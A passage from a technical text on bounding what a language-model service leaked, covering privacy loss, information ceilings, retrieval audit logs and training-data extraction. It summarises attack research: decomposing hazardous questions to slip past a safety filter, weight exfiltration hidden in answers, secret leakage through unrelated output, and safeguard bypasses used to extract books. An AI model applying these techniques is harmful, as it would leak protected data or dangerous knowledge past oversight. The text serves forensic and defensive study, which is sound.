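Private retrieval shows a similar gap. Wu and colleagues tested an attack that uses 30 questions about a document to infer whether it is in the collection. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the attack scored about 0.6 on an unprotected system and about 0.5 on their private system at $\varepsilon=10$. But $\varepsilon=10$ allows a score of up to 0.99995, so a better attack might still succeed.

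### The loss from a logged answer

Few services have any of these protections. An investigator can still ask how far a particular answer shifted the odds that a particular record was in the training data. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y=y_1,\dots,y_n$ the tokens of the answer, and $r$ the record. The privacy loss defined in the previous section, written out token by token, is

$$L(y)=\ln\frac{P(y\mid x,\text{ trained with }r)}{P(y\mid x,\text{ trained without }r)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_{\text{with}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p_{\text{without}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

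For the memorised phone number, each digit contributes about 2.3, and the total is 23.

To estimate what a logged answer revealed about a training record, a defender can compare the answer's probability under the queried model with its probability under a model that never saw the record. The first probability is easy to compute if the defender still has the exact model and sampling settings, because running the model once over the logged answer gives the probability of each token. The second normally requires training a new model from the beginning. Training VaultGemma, a small model, took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, and fifty suspect records would need fifty such runs. Training is also partly random, so the defender should repeat each run several times to separate the effect of the record from chance.

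An approach that takes less compute is to train perhaps 20 models on random halves of the data. About half of the models will have trained on any given record, so the same 20 can be used to test every record. However, they only approximate the real model, and 20 training runs still take far too much compute if the model is large. Systems such as adaptive PMixED avoid this problem because they already have separate models, and leaving one out of the average takes almost no compute. But this gives the privacy loss for the whole part of the data that model was trained on, not for a single record.

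The same calculation takes far less compute for a document in the context, because removing it requires no training. The investigator runs the logged answer through the model again without the document and compares the probabilities. If a bank's assistant gave an applicant's income with a probability of 0.6 with the loan file and 0.0001 without it, the ratio is 6,000. For 100 answers with five documents each, this takes about 600 runs. The log must contain the full context. The investigator should also repeat the retrieval step, since another document might have taken the missing one's place.

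To find out which detail in the file leaked, the investigator can change a single detail, such as the income, and leave the rest as it is. If the model is much more likely to give the logged answer with the real income than with any plausible substitute, the answer revealed the income, even if the figure doesn't appear in it.

### What one unit of protection covers

VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Long documents span several sequences, and the training process could include the same document up to seven times. For a secret that appears in $m$ sequences, the guarantee weakens to an epsilon of $m\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows even faster. With seven sequences, epsilon is 14, which allows an adversary's odds to shift by a factor of about 1.2 million. With thirteen, $\delta$ exceeds 1 and the guarantee is empty, so a password posted on thirteen web pages may have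 no formal protection.

Zhang calculates that in retrieval, an epsilon of 10 per document becomes 200 for a patient with 20 records. An operator can avoid this by grouping the data by person first. PMixED's guarantee covers a whole part of the dataset, so it protects all of a person's records if they are in the same part.

A privacy guarantee from training does not cover text in the model's context. If a model trained with an epsilon of 2 is given a loan file and repeats it word for word, the guarantee still holds, because the file was never in the training data.

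Differential privacy also does not limit what an intruder can learn from the model's abilities. It hides what one record contributes but is designed to preserve what many records have in common. A model that learned to find software flaws from thousands of examples can still explain such flaws to an intruder, and its epsilon would be the same whether the intruder asked for a simple website or a working exploit.

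## Information-theoretic ceilings on what a transcript can carry

Most services add no calibrated noise to their answers, so an investigator has no epsilon to add up. But a transcript of limited length has a limited number of possible versions, which limits how much it can reveal. For example, ten yes-or-no answers can improve an intruder's chance of guessing a door code by a factor of at most 1,024. The same argument applies to free text, but the limit depends on how one measures information.

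### Entropy, mutual information and min-entropy leakage

The *entropy* of a secret $X$ is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

$$H(X)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}.$$

A door code picked at random from a million possibilities has an entropy of 19.9 bits. If half of all offices keep the factory setting, 000000, and the rest pick at random, the entropy is about 11 bits. That seems to give an intruder one chance in 2,000 of guessing an office's code on the first try, but an intruder who tries 000000 gets into half of the offices.

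*Mutual information* is the average amount by which seeing the transcript $Y$ lowers the entropy of the secret:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Mutual information can be a poor guide to how easily an adversary can guess a secret. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two programs that take a secret number, here a random 128-bit key. The first prints the whole key if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last 17 bits. The mutual information is about 16.2 bits for the first program and 17 for the second, so by this measure the second leaks slightly more. But the first reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the second leaves an adversary with a 1 in $2^{111}$ chance of guessing it in one try.

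Fano's inequality uses mutual information to limit how often a guess can succeed, but the limit can be very loose. In another of Smith's examples, a program reveals five bits of a 32-bit number. Fano's inequality guarantees only that a guess at the number will fail at least 81% of the time, but it actually fails more than 99.999999% of the time.

Smith therefore starts from the chance of guessing. Let $V(X)$ be the probability that the intruder's best single guess is right before seeing the transcript, and $V(X\mid Y)$ the average probability afterwards. The *min-entropy leakage* is

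$$L=\log_2\frac{V(X\mid Y)}{V(X)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V(X\mid Y)=2^{L}\,V(X).$$

Each bit of min-entropy leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess. By this measure, the program that sometimes prints the whole key leaks about 125 bits, and the one that prints 17 bits leaks 17. An investigator needs this measure for an upper bound.

### Counting tokens

If a transcript can take $M$ different forms, its min-entropy leakage is at most $\log_2 M$. The proof uses only the fact that no probability exceeds 1:

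$$V(X\mid Y)=\sum_y\max_x P(y\mid x)\,P(x)\;\le\;\sum_y\max_x P(x)=M\,V(X).$$

The argument holds whether or not the model samples its answers, and also when the intruder chooses each question after reading the previous answer. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) shows that one can treat the intruder's whole plan as fixed in advance, including how each answer will determine the next question. The answers then determine the rest of the transcript, so it is enough to count the possible sequences of answers. The limit also covers secrets that the system never held but that are related to something it did, such as a relative's illness that someone could infer from a patient's file.

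For $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $v$, there are $v^N$ possible sequences, so

$$L\le N\log_2 v.$$

$N$ must include the end marker of each answer, and a refusal or error message from outside the model counts as an extra symbol. Suppose an intruder collected 24,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model with a vocabulary of 128,000. Each token carries at most 16.97 bits, so the 24 million tokens carry at most 407 million bits, or 51 megabytes.

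This calculation doesn't require the text of the prompts or answers. A provider that deleted them all may still have token counts in its billing records, and it can add these up across all the accounts that might have been working together.

If the text of the transcript survives, the investigator can often set a lower ceiling than a token count gives. Smith contrasts guessing a password with searching for it by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. A token count gives twenty queries of either kind the same ceiling. But twenty guesses at the door code, each answered "right" or "wrong", have only 21 distinguishable outcomes, because the search ends once a guess is right, while twenty halving questions have over a million.

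Real text is also far more predictable than a random string of tokens. By Bayes' rule, seeing a particular transcript $y$ multiplies the probability of any candidate secret $x$ by

$$\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}\le\frac{1}{P(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of the transcript to someone who knows the questions but not the secret. If the tokens average one bit of surprise each to such a person, the ceiling for the 24 million tokens falls from 51 megabytes to 3.

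The served model's own probabilities are the wrong basis for calculating that surprise. A model with the door code in its context may print it with near certainty, so its entropy is close to zero even though the answer reveals all 19.9 bits. Entropy can also be too high, since a thousand simulated dice rolls have high entropy but may reveal nothing secret. A reasonable substitute is to run a similar model, without the secret, over the logged answers. On average this overstates the surprise, which is the safe direction, but it gives an estimate rather than a proved limit like the 51 megabytes.

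Returning token probabilities greatly raises the ceiling, because each probability is an additional output. The table assumes the service sends each one as a 32-bit number.

| What the service returned | Bits per token, at most | Ceiling for 24 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text averaging one bit of surprise | 1 | 3 MB |
| Any text | 17 | 51 MB |
| Text and the 20 most likely tokens, with probabilities | 997 | 3 GB |
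| Text and the probability of every token | 4.1 million | 12.3 TB |

Most of this capacity goes unused, since the probabilities are closely related to one another and their last digits are partly rounding error. But an investigator who doesn't know whether the service returned probabilities has to use the higher figure.

### Large secrets and small ones

The ceiling is most useful when the secret is much larger than the transcript. If a model's parameters take up a terabyte, 51 megabytes is about 0.005% of them. Copying all of them would take about 470 billion tokens of text, so the 24 million in the example cannot contain a full copy.

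In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to a much stronger attacker, who controls the server and hides pieces of the parameters in ordinary-looking answers. Their defence logs the random seed behind each answer, reruns a random selection of answers on a trusted machine and checks whether the tokens match. An unchecked token can carry up to $\log_2 v$ bits. In a checked answer, the attacker can hide data only within the small differences that hardware causes between honest runs. For a one-terabyte model whose server sends out about a terabyte a day, they estimate that the defence extends the theft from about one day to more than 200. An ordinary attacker who can only query the model cannot make the server encode its parameters this way, and will learn far less than the ceiling allows.

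Even for model parameters, the transcript's capacity has to be compared with the size of what the intruder was missing. If the service runs a public model with a private 20-megabyte adjustment, the whole adjustment would fit in the transcript. The ceiling also applies to an exact copy of the parameters, and a useful imitation of the model may need much less information.

The ceiling is useless for small secrets because even a short answer has room for them. A four-digit PIN fits in one token, and a 128-bit encryption key fits in eight. An answer of 1,000 tokens has room for 132 such keys.

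Recent experiments show that small secrets can leak through text that never mentions them. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in a small open model's context, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for unrelated output. The PIN slightly shifted the probabilities of other tokens. They discarded every answer that contained the PIN or anything close to it, then compared how well each of the 10,000 possible PINs explained the rest. From about 20 answers per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly. A related test, which had to determine whether the context held one of four PINs or none, did no better than chance when the task allowed almost no variation in the output.

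Their method requires the model's parameters, which the defender has but an outside intruder normally lacks. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) needed only the text of the answers. They trained a separate decoder for each of eight proprietary models and recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, though the decoders for two of the models never did better than chance at that length. Decoding also required knowing the secret's length.

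Their results also illustrate Smith's warning. A two-digit secret starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and the lowest remaining uncertainty they measured for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.06 bits. In the best case, the decoder guessed every secret correctly, although 2.06 bits might suggest a one-in-four chance of a correct guess. It succeeded because its top choice was right even when it gave that choice a modest probability.

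A text search of such a log would find nothing, while the token-count ceiling would not rule out complete disclosure. The investigator can narrow this gap by rerunning the logged answers with substitute secrets in the context, as described in the previous section.

### Adversaries who combine permitted answers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines an *inferential adversary* as someone who pieces together a forbidden conclusion from answers that are each acceptable. The paper contrasts this with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. An inferential adversary can succeed to any degree, whereas a jailbreak either works or fails.

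Let $p_0$ be the adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the exchange, and $p_1$ the confidence afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

$$p_1\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The measure counts a rise in the adversary's confidence from 10% to 90% as 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.03 bits, although the ratio is the same, because the adversary still doesn't know the answer. Unlike mutual information, the measure ignores confidence gained in harmless answers.

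The test used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small model broke each question into innocuous parts, asked a larger model each part and combined the replies. With one small model, this method leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreaking method. With another, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. The filter flagged the piecemeal method less than once per attack on average, so an investigator who reads only the flagged exchanges will miss most of the attack.

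Suppose a safeguard limits the expected leakage from any single exchange to $\epsilon$ (a different quantity from the epsilon of differential privacy). For $k$ exchanges, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total is at most

$$k\epsilon+\sum_{j=2}^{k} I(\text{exchange } j;\ \text{earlier exchanges}\mid\text{the forbidden answer}).$$

The sum is a correlation term, and it can account for the whole leak. Suppose an assistant gives out a random six-digit number in one answer, and in another adds that number to the door code and gives the last six digits of the total. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the code, so $\epsilon$ is zero, but together they reveal all 19.9 bits, all of which come from the correlation term. The term is zero if the answers are independent of one another given the forbidden answer. An investigator can rarely show this independence for a real conversation. The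 theorem also covers a fixed set of questions, whereas intruders adapt theirs.

Enforcing a limit on leakage can make a model much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that returns the real answer with probability $\epsilon$, the leakage allowed per exchange, divided by the worst possible leakage from one exchange, and otherwise returns nothing. If one answer could leak two bits and the operator wants at most one bit over 100 independent exchanges, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the service answers one question in 200. Harmless questions that go through the safeguard are answered just as rarely. A more selective safeguard could answer more of them, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard of this kind restricts honest users whose questions overlap heavily with the forbidden ones.

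Almost no service enforces such a limit, but an investigator can still use the measure behind it. They can list the relevant dangerous questions, have a weaker model answer them with and without the intruder's transcript, and compare its confidence in the right answers. A large rise is good evidence that the transcript helped, but a small one is weak evidence that it didn't, since a human expert might have learned more from the same transcript.

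### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, connect leakage to the number of queries an attack needs. If each reply carries $I$ bits of mutual information about the attacker's target, and the attacker will tolerate a failure probability $p$, their formula for the minimum number of queries is

$$N=\frac{\log_2(1/p)}{I}.$$

At 0.01 bits per query and a 1% chance of failure, this gives 664 queries. At 0.1 bits it gives 66.

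They tested this inverse law on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks aimed to extract system prompts, bypass safeguards or recover text that a model had been made to forget. For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries. On a logarithmic plot, the slopes for the seven models lay between −0.97 and −1.03, close to the −1 that the law predicts. Attacks that didn't adapt showed no such pattern.

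Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Those who saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. A log of 50 queries might therefore look too short for a successful attack but be long enough if the service displayed the reasoning.

The law is a measured regularity and should not be used as an upper bound on disclosure. It fails in a simple case, although Kaneko and Baldwin present it as a theorem. If the target is one yes-or-no fact and a reply states it outright, one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for a failure probability of 1%. They also estimated the mutual information with methods that give lower bounds, so the true leakage may have been higher. In the tests of safeguards, the target was whether the reply would be harmful, so the bits do not measure how much dangerous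 knowledge the reply contained.

### What a count of bits leaves out

Even the proved token-count ceiling limits only how much the intruder's chances improved. If the intruder already knew all but ten bits of an encryption key, one token could supply the rest. The ceiling also covers only the counted outputs. If the service streamed its answers, the timing of each token may have carried information that a transcript doesn't record.

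The number of bits also does not indicate the harm. A "yes" to a question about someone's diagnosis carries at most one bit, while the code for a few simple websites, such as those the Mythos group reportedly built, could take up megabytes.

The problem is worse for dangerous know-how, because the ceiling assumes an intruder with unlimited computing power. OpenBSD's source code is public, so such an intruder could in principle have found the 27-year-old flaw without help, and a model that points it out gives them no new information in the strict sense. But a real intruder might never have found the flaw, and so gains a great deal from being told. Counting bits therefore gives no upper bound on what the answers enabled someone to do.

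## Protected text: what the model could read and what it repeated

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much information a transcript can carry, but it does not identify which document or whose record an intruder saw. If the defender still has the protected text, a log of what the model read while answering helps narrow down what it could have revealed, and comparing the answers with the text shows some of what it did reveal.

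### Database queries that used a protected record

*Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) describes how to trace what a database query read. In its example, Alice has a blood test at a company that promises not to share patient data, then starts receiving advertisements for a diabetes test. She wants to know who has seen her results.

Saving the output of every query would not always answer her question. A query for the addresses of all patients with diabetes returns only addresses, but it still reveals that everyone on the list has diabetes. Agrawal and colleagues' system therefore logs the text of each query, with the time, the user and the stated purpose. It also copies every change in the data to *backlog tables*, so an investigator can rebuild the database as it stood when a query ran.

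The investigator describes the protected data in an *audit expression*, which looks much like a database query. It might specify the disease column for every patient in ZIP code 95120. A row of the database is *indispensable* to a query if removing it would change the result. A logged query is *suspicious* if it used every column named in the audit expression and at least one row is indispensable to both the query and the expression. The query for addresses used the disease column to select patients with diabetes, so it is suspicious if any of them lived in 95120 at the time.

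Suppose Alice has both cancer and diabetes, and the audit expression covers the addresses of cancer patients. The address query returned her address because of her diabetes. Nobody reading the list would learn that she has cancer, so the audit does not flag the query.

If Alice earns exactly the average salary in her department, removing her row leaves the average unchanged, even though her salary went into it. For averages, the audit therefore ignores the averaging step and checks which rows the database used to calculate the result.

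The runtime overhead is modest. A query that only reads data needs one extra log entry, but in tests, keeping old versions made single-row updates take three to four times as long.

The method does not give a complete upper bound. It checks each query separately, so it misses secrets that someone works out by combining totals. It also assumes that the user has no outside knowledge, so it misses what people can learn from an absence. If Bob's address is not on the list of diabetic patients' addresses, an intruder who knows that Bob is a patient learns that he does not have diabetes. The audit finds no disclosure about Bob because the list would be the same without his row.

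Several queries can also expose something that none of them exposes alone. One query might return patients' names and record numbers, and another might return record numbers and diseases. Neither query uses both the name and disease columns, but anyone with both results can link names to diseases by record number. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, studied how to check a batch of queries against a *forbidden view*, the part of the database meant to stay secret. They compared several definitions of a suspicious batch, which differ in how much they detect and how hard they are to check.

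In an earlier paper, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas give an efficient way to check a batch of queries against the actual data, and prove that the check is NP-hard if it must cover every database the queries might have run on. An investigator who has kept the old data can use the efficient version.

### The documents in an intruder's contexts

In a language model service with retrieval, the documents that the software copied into the intruder's contexts play the same role as the rows that a query used. Let $S$ be the whole document store, $C$ the context and $Y$ the answer. Once the context is fixed, the rest of the store has no effect on the answer:

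$$P(Y\mid C,S)=P(Y\mid C).$$

Suppose a bank's assistant can search 10,000 loan files, and the records show that 300 of them entered the model's context during the intruder's queries. The answers to those queries cannot have passed on the text of the other 9,700. This holds even if the model paraphrased, translated or encoded what it read, so checking the records gives a much stronger result than searching the answers for text from the files.

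Absences are again an exception. The retrieval software compares each question with the whole store, so its choice of documents reveals something about the ones it left out. An intruder who asks for a named person's loan file and gets only unrelated material may conclude that the person is not a customer. A choice of five documents out of 10,000 carries at most about 66 bits, even counting their order, so 100 such choices carry less than a kilobyte. That is far too little to contain the text of the loan files, but enough to reveal whether 100 named people are customers.

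The limit is tighter if the log identifies passages as well as files. If the software copied only one paragraph of a 200-page contract into the context, the other pages were not exposed. The defender also needs the version that the model read, because someone may have deleted a paragraph from the contract after the intrusion. Agrawal and colleagues kept backlog tables for the same reason.

This upper bound fails if protected text can reach the model without appearing in the retrieval records. Many assistants can call tools while they work, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page or run a program, and the results go into the context. A log that covers only the initial retrieval omits these results. A mailbox search may show the model the opening lines of 20 emails without opening any of them, so a list of opened emails would be incomplete too.

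Some assistants also save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. Suppose an employee discusses a loan on Monday, and the assistant saves a note that the bank refused it because of undisclosed debts. If the intruder's conversation on Tuesday uses the same saved notes, the intruder can learn about the debts even if the loan file never enters that conversation's context. To include such information in the upper bound, the defender needs to know which documents each note came from.

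A cache causes a similar problem. A service may store its answer to a common question and return it to the next person who asks. The second request involves no retrieval, so its log entry lists no documents, and the investigator has to find the documents behind the original answer. If developers fine-tuned the model on the same loan files, it can also repeat them without retrieving anything.

### Files missing from the Copilot audit log

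Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read a file without the file's name appearing in the audit log. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found the problem in July 2025. The log normally names a file that a user asks Copilot to summarise, but Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that the name was missing if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file. Korman noticed this by chance while trying to produce log entries for a test, so other customers had probably triggered it without knowing.

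Korman reported it to Microsoft, which classified it as "important" and said a full fix would be out by 17 August. By Korman's account, Microsoft declined to assign a CVE number (a public identifier for a vulnerability) and said on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers. The problem was at least a year old, since Michael Bargury had shown it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*, a news report on the affair.

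The fix seems to work. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which Copilot was told to summarise a document without linking to it, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. Microsoft's documentation describes a field that lists every file, email or other item Copilot accessed, with its sensitivity label and whether a policy blocked the access. The same records identify prompts and answers only by number, so an investigator must get the text from another system. According to Microsoft's training material, the audit log also does not support Copilot interactions in Teams when transcripts are off.

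If a log entry from before the fix names no file, Copilot may still have read one. This is worse than a random fault because an intruder who knew about it could choose which files to keep out of the log.

Office 365 IT Pros points out that Copilot can open only what the signed-in user is allowed to open. A list of everything the compromised account could read at the time therefore still gives an upper bound on what Copilot could have disclosed from the company's files. This bound is weaker, because the list may contain 40,000 files instead of three, but the investigator can search any surviving answers for text from those files.

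### Searching for training text

Retrieval records do not help with training data, because every training document may have affected the model's parameters and therefore every answer. Unless the developer trained the model with differential privacy, the investigator usually has no useful upper bound on what an answer could reveal about a particular document. The investigator can still find a lower bound by searching the answers for passages from the training data.

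The training data may contain trillions of tokens, so the search needs an index. A *suffix array* lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the word "banana" as an example. The sorted list, without the end marker, is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". To find "ana", the software looks in the middle of the list, decides which half must contain it, and repeats with that half. All occurrences of "ana" are next to each other in the list. For 4.6 trillion tokens, the search takes about 42 steps.

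*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compare a model's answers with all of its training data. It covers the open OLMo models, whose developers have published the data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents. OLMoTrace relies on infini-gram, a search engine that stores suffix arrays on fast disks.

For each token of an answer, OLMoTrace looks up the text from that token to the end of the answer in a sorted list of training text. That exact text is probably not in the training data, but the place where it would appear in the list is next to the training text that matches the most of it, so a single lookup finds the longest match starting at that token. The system then removes matches that lie inside longer ones. For answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took about 4.5 seconds.

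OLMoTrace is designed for curious users, so an investigator would need to change some of its settings. It keeps only the most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It also ends a match at a full stop or a line break, so a copied page would appear as many separate sentences. An investigator should keep every match and join neighbouring ones from the same document.

As Liu and colleagues warn, a match does not prove that the model learned the words from that document. The search also requires the full training data, which outsiders rarely have. A company that runs someone else's model may therefore have a complete log of the model's answers but no training data to compare them with.

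### How long a match must be

A model can reproduce a short stretch of text without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 that were too recent to be in it. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the older passages and 1.8% of the newer ones. About a quarter of the matches on the older passages could therefore be due to predictable text rather than memorisation.

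Requiring the next 50 tokens to match lowered the rate for the older passages to 0.7%. Only one newer passage matched, and its text turned out to be in the training data. The longer requirement removed almost all the false alarms but also many matches that were probably genuine.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on copyrighted books. It measured what share of each book's words appeared in matching runs of at least five words, pooled over 100 answers for each excerpt. By this measure, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026) disputes these results in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, and says that this research usually requires matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

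The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could produce some five-word matches by rearranging words from the summary. The study removed longer phrases that appeared in both the prompt and the answer, but this would not catch rearranged words. The study also did not test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches to expect without memorisation. Cooper found that 24 of the 243 results put coverage at 20–51% even though no answer copied more than 20 words in a row from its excerpt. These objections seriously weaken the coverage figures but do not affect the longest copied passages, one of which ran to about 460 words.

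An investigator also has to account for text the intruder supplied. If an intruder pastes in a contract and asks for a list of its clauses, the answer will closely match the contract, but the intruder already had that text.

A 50-token minimum is far too strict for short secrets. A phone number is only a few tokens long, and revealing a correct one can do real harm. Suppose the training data contains a million different ten-digit phone numbers. A random ten-digit number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching one of them, so a log with 20,000 invented numbers would contain about two accidental matches. But if the intruder asked for a particular person's number and the model gave the right one, the chance that a random number would have matched is about one in ten billion. An investigator should therefore consider how likely a match is to arise by chance, and length is only a rough guide to that.

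### Changed words and paraphrase

One changed word splits a long exact match in two. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore joined matching runs of words separated by at most two words, then discarded anything shorter than 20 words. They next joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. They accepted that this would miss some genuine copying because they wanted very few false alarms.

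Code is easy to disguise because renaming every variable does not change what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. The renaming had broken the code into short pieces that appear in many other programs. Comparing sets of small features, called fingerprints, is less sensitive to renaming because it does not need one continuous match.

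A search for shared wording cannot detect full paraphrase. When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the same characters and similar events in different words, and their method counted none of it as copied. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even measures that compare the meaning of two texts have trouble detecting borrowed structure or style.

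Leaving out paraphrase makes sense when the aim is to prove that a model memorised a text, but it can badly understate the loss of confidential information. A hospital letter might say that a patient "was found to have type 2 diabetes in March". A model that answers "she has been diabetic since the spring" has disclosed the diagnosis while using hardly any of the letter's words. For confidential records, the investigator should list the important facts, have a person or another model look for each one in the answers, and include any that are found in the lower bound.

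### How much text models have repeated

Researchers showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could repeat parts of its training data. In 2023, others extracted training text from ChatGPT, including one passage of just over 4,000 characters. Later researchers extracted much more text. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

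| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Follow-up requests | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by risk. The researchers also had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than that chapter.

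Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all the models' training data had been collected. None of the models could continue its opening.

These results show that a few hundred requests can be enough to copy a book, but they are a poor guide to the risk for a private email. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, as famous novels do. The four models are also old, so a defender should test the exact model that the intruder used.

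### The chance that repeated sampling produced a passage

A defender who has the prompts but not the answers can still estimate whether the intruder received a particular passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) set out the method. Let $z$ be a passage of $\ell$ tokens. The chance that the model produces all of it in response to the prompt $x$ is

$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell}p(z_t\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

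As with a logged answer, the defender can calculate the chance that the model would produce a passage by running the model over it once. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives an example in which the model assigns each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, so the chance of producing the whole passage is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

If an intruder sends the same prompt $n$ times and the service samples each answer independently, the chance of getting the passage at least once is

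$$1-(1-p_z)^n.$$

With a 0.5% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 40% chance of success. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to find the number of attempts needed for a given chance, which here is about 580 for 95%. If the log contains different prompts, the defender calculates $p_z$ for each and multiplies the chances of failure together. The result is an estimate of what the intruder received, not an upper or lower bound. The calculation requires the same model and sampling settings that the service used. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, which would be false if a cache returned one stored answer 100 times.

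Counting only exact copies can understate the risk. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that for many works, a model may produce hundreds of other outputs for each exact 50-token copy, but that many of those outputs are near-exact copies. The defender can allow for this by adding up the probabilities of all versions within a few tokens of the original. There are usually too many versions to list, so the sum over those the defender does list will be too low.

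The calculation also separates what a model has memorised from what an intruder could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, giving the model 50 tokens at a time and calculating the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than the model gave to any passage in a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that an intruder would have a 95% chance of extracting exactly in 100,000 attempts.

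Some of the memorised passages had almost no chance of appearing. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. At 1,000 attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The intruder would also need to know the 50 tokens that precede the passage, or find another prompt that works as well. These figures apply only to an intruder who could only query the model, because someone who has stolen the parameters has better options than repeated sampling.

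### What membership inference adds

*Membership inference* applies the membership tests described earlier to a model's training data. It can expose someone even if the model never repeats the text. If a clinic trained a model on letters to its HIV patients, confirming that a letter to a named person was in the training data would reveal that person's diagnosis.

Cooper and colleagues give a test with a known rate of false alarms. The tester calculates how likely the model is to produce the suspected text, then does the same for $N$ similar texts that were definitely not in the training data. If $m$ of those score at least as high as the suspected text, the test result is

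$$\hat p=\frac{1+m}{N+1}.$$

If none of 999 comparison texts scores as high as the suspected text, $\hat p$ is 0.001. A similar text from outside the training data would get a value this low at most one time in a thousand. The comparison texts must resemble the suspected text in source, format and length, because a model predicts some kinds of writing better than others.

The false-alarm rate applies to each text separately. If an intruder tests 10,000 letters that were not in the training data and accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the test will wrongly flag about 100 of them as training data. A text that the test does not flag may still have been in the training data, since models do not memorise everything they are trained on.

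A developer can usually look up whether a letter was in the training data, so the test is more useful for estimating what the intruder could have concluded. An intruder who runs it this way must already have at least part of the letter and normally includes some of it in the prompts, so the investigator should search both the prompts and the answers for protected text. If the service returned token probabilities, a few queries may have been enough. If it returned only answers, the intruder would have had to estimate the text's probability by repeated sampling, which is infeasible for the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model is very unlikely to produce.

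### How far apart the bounds are

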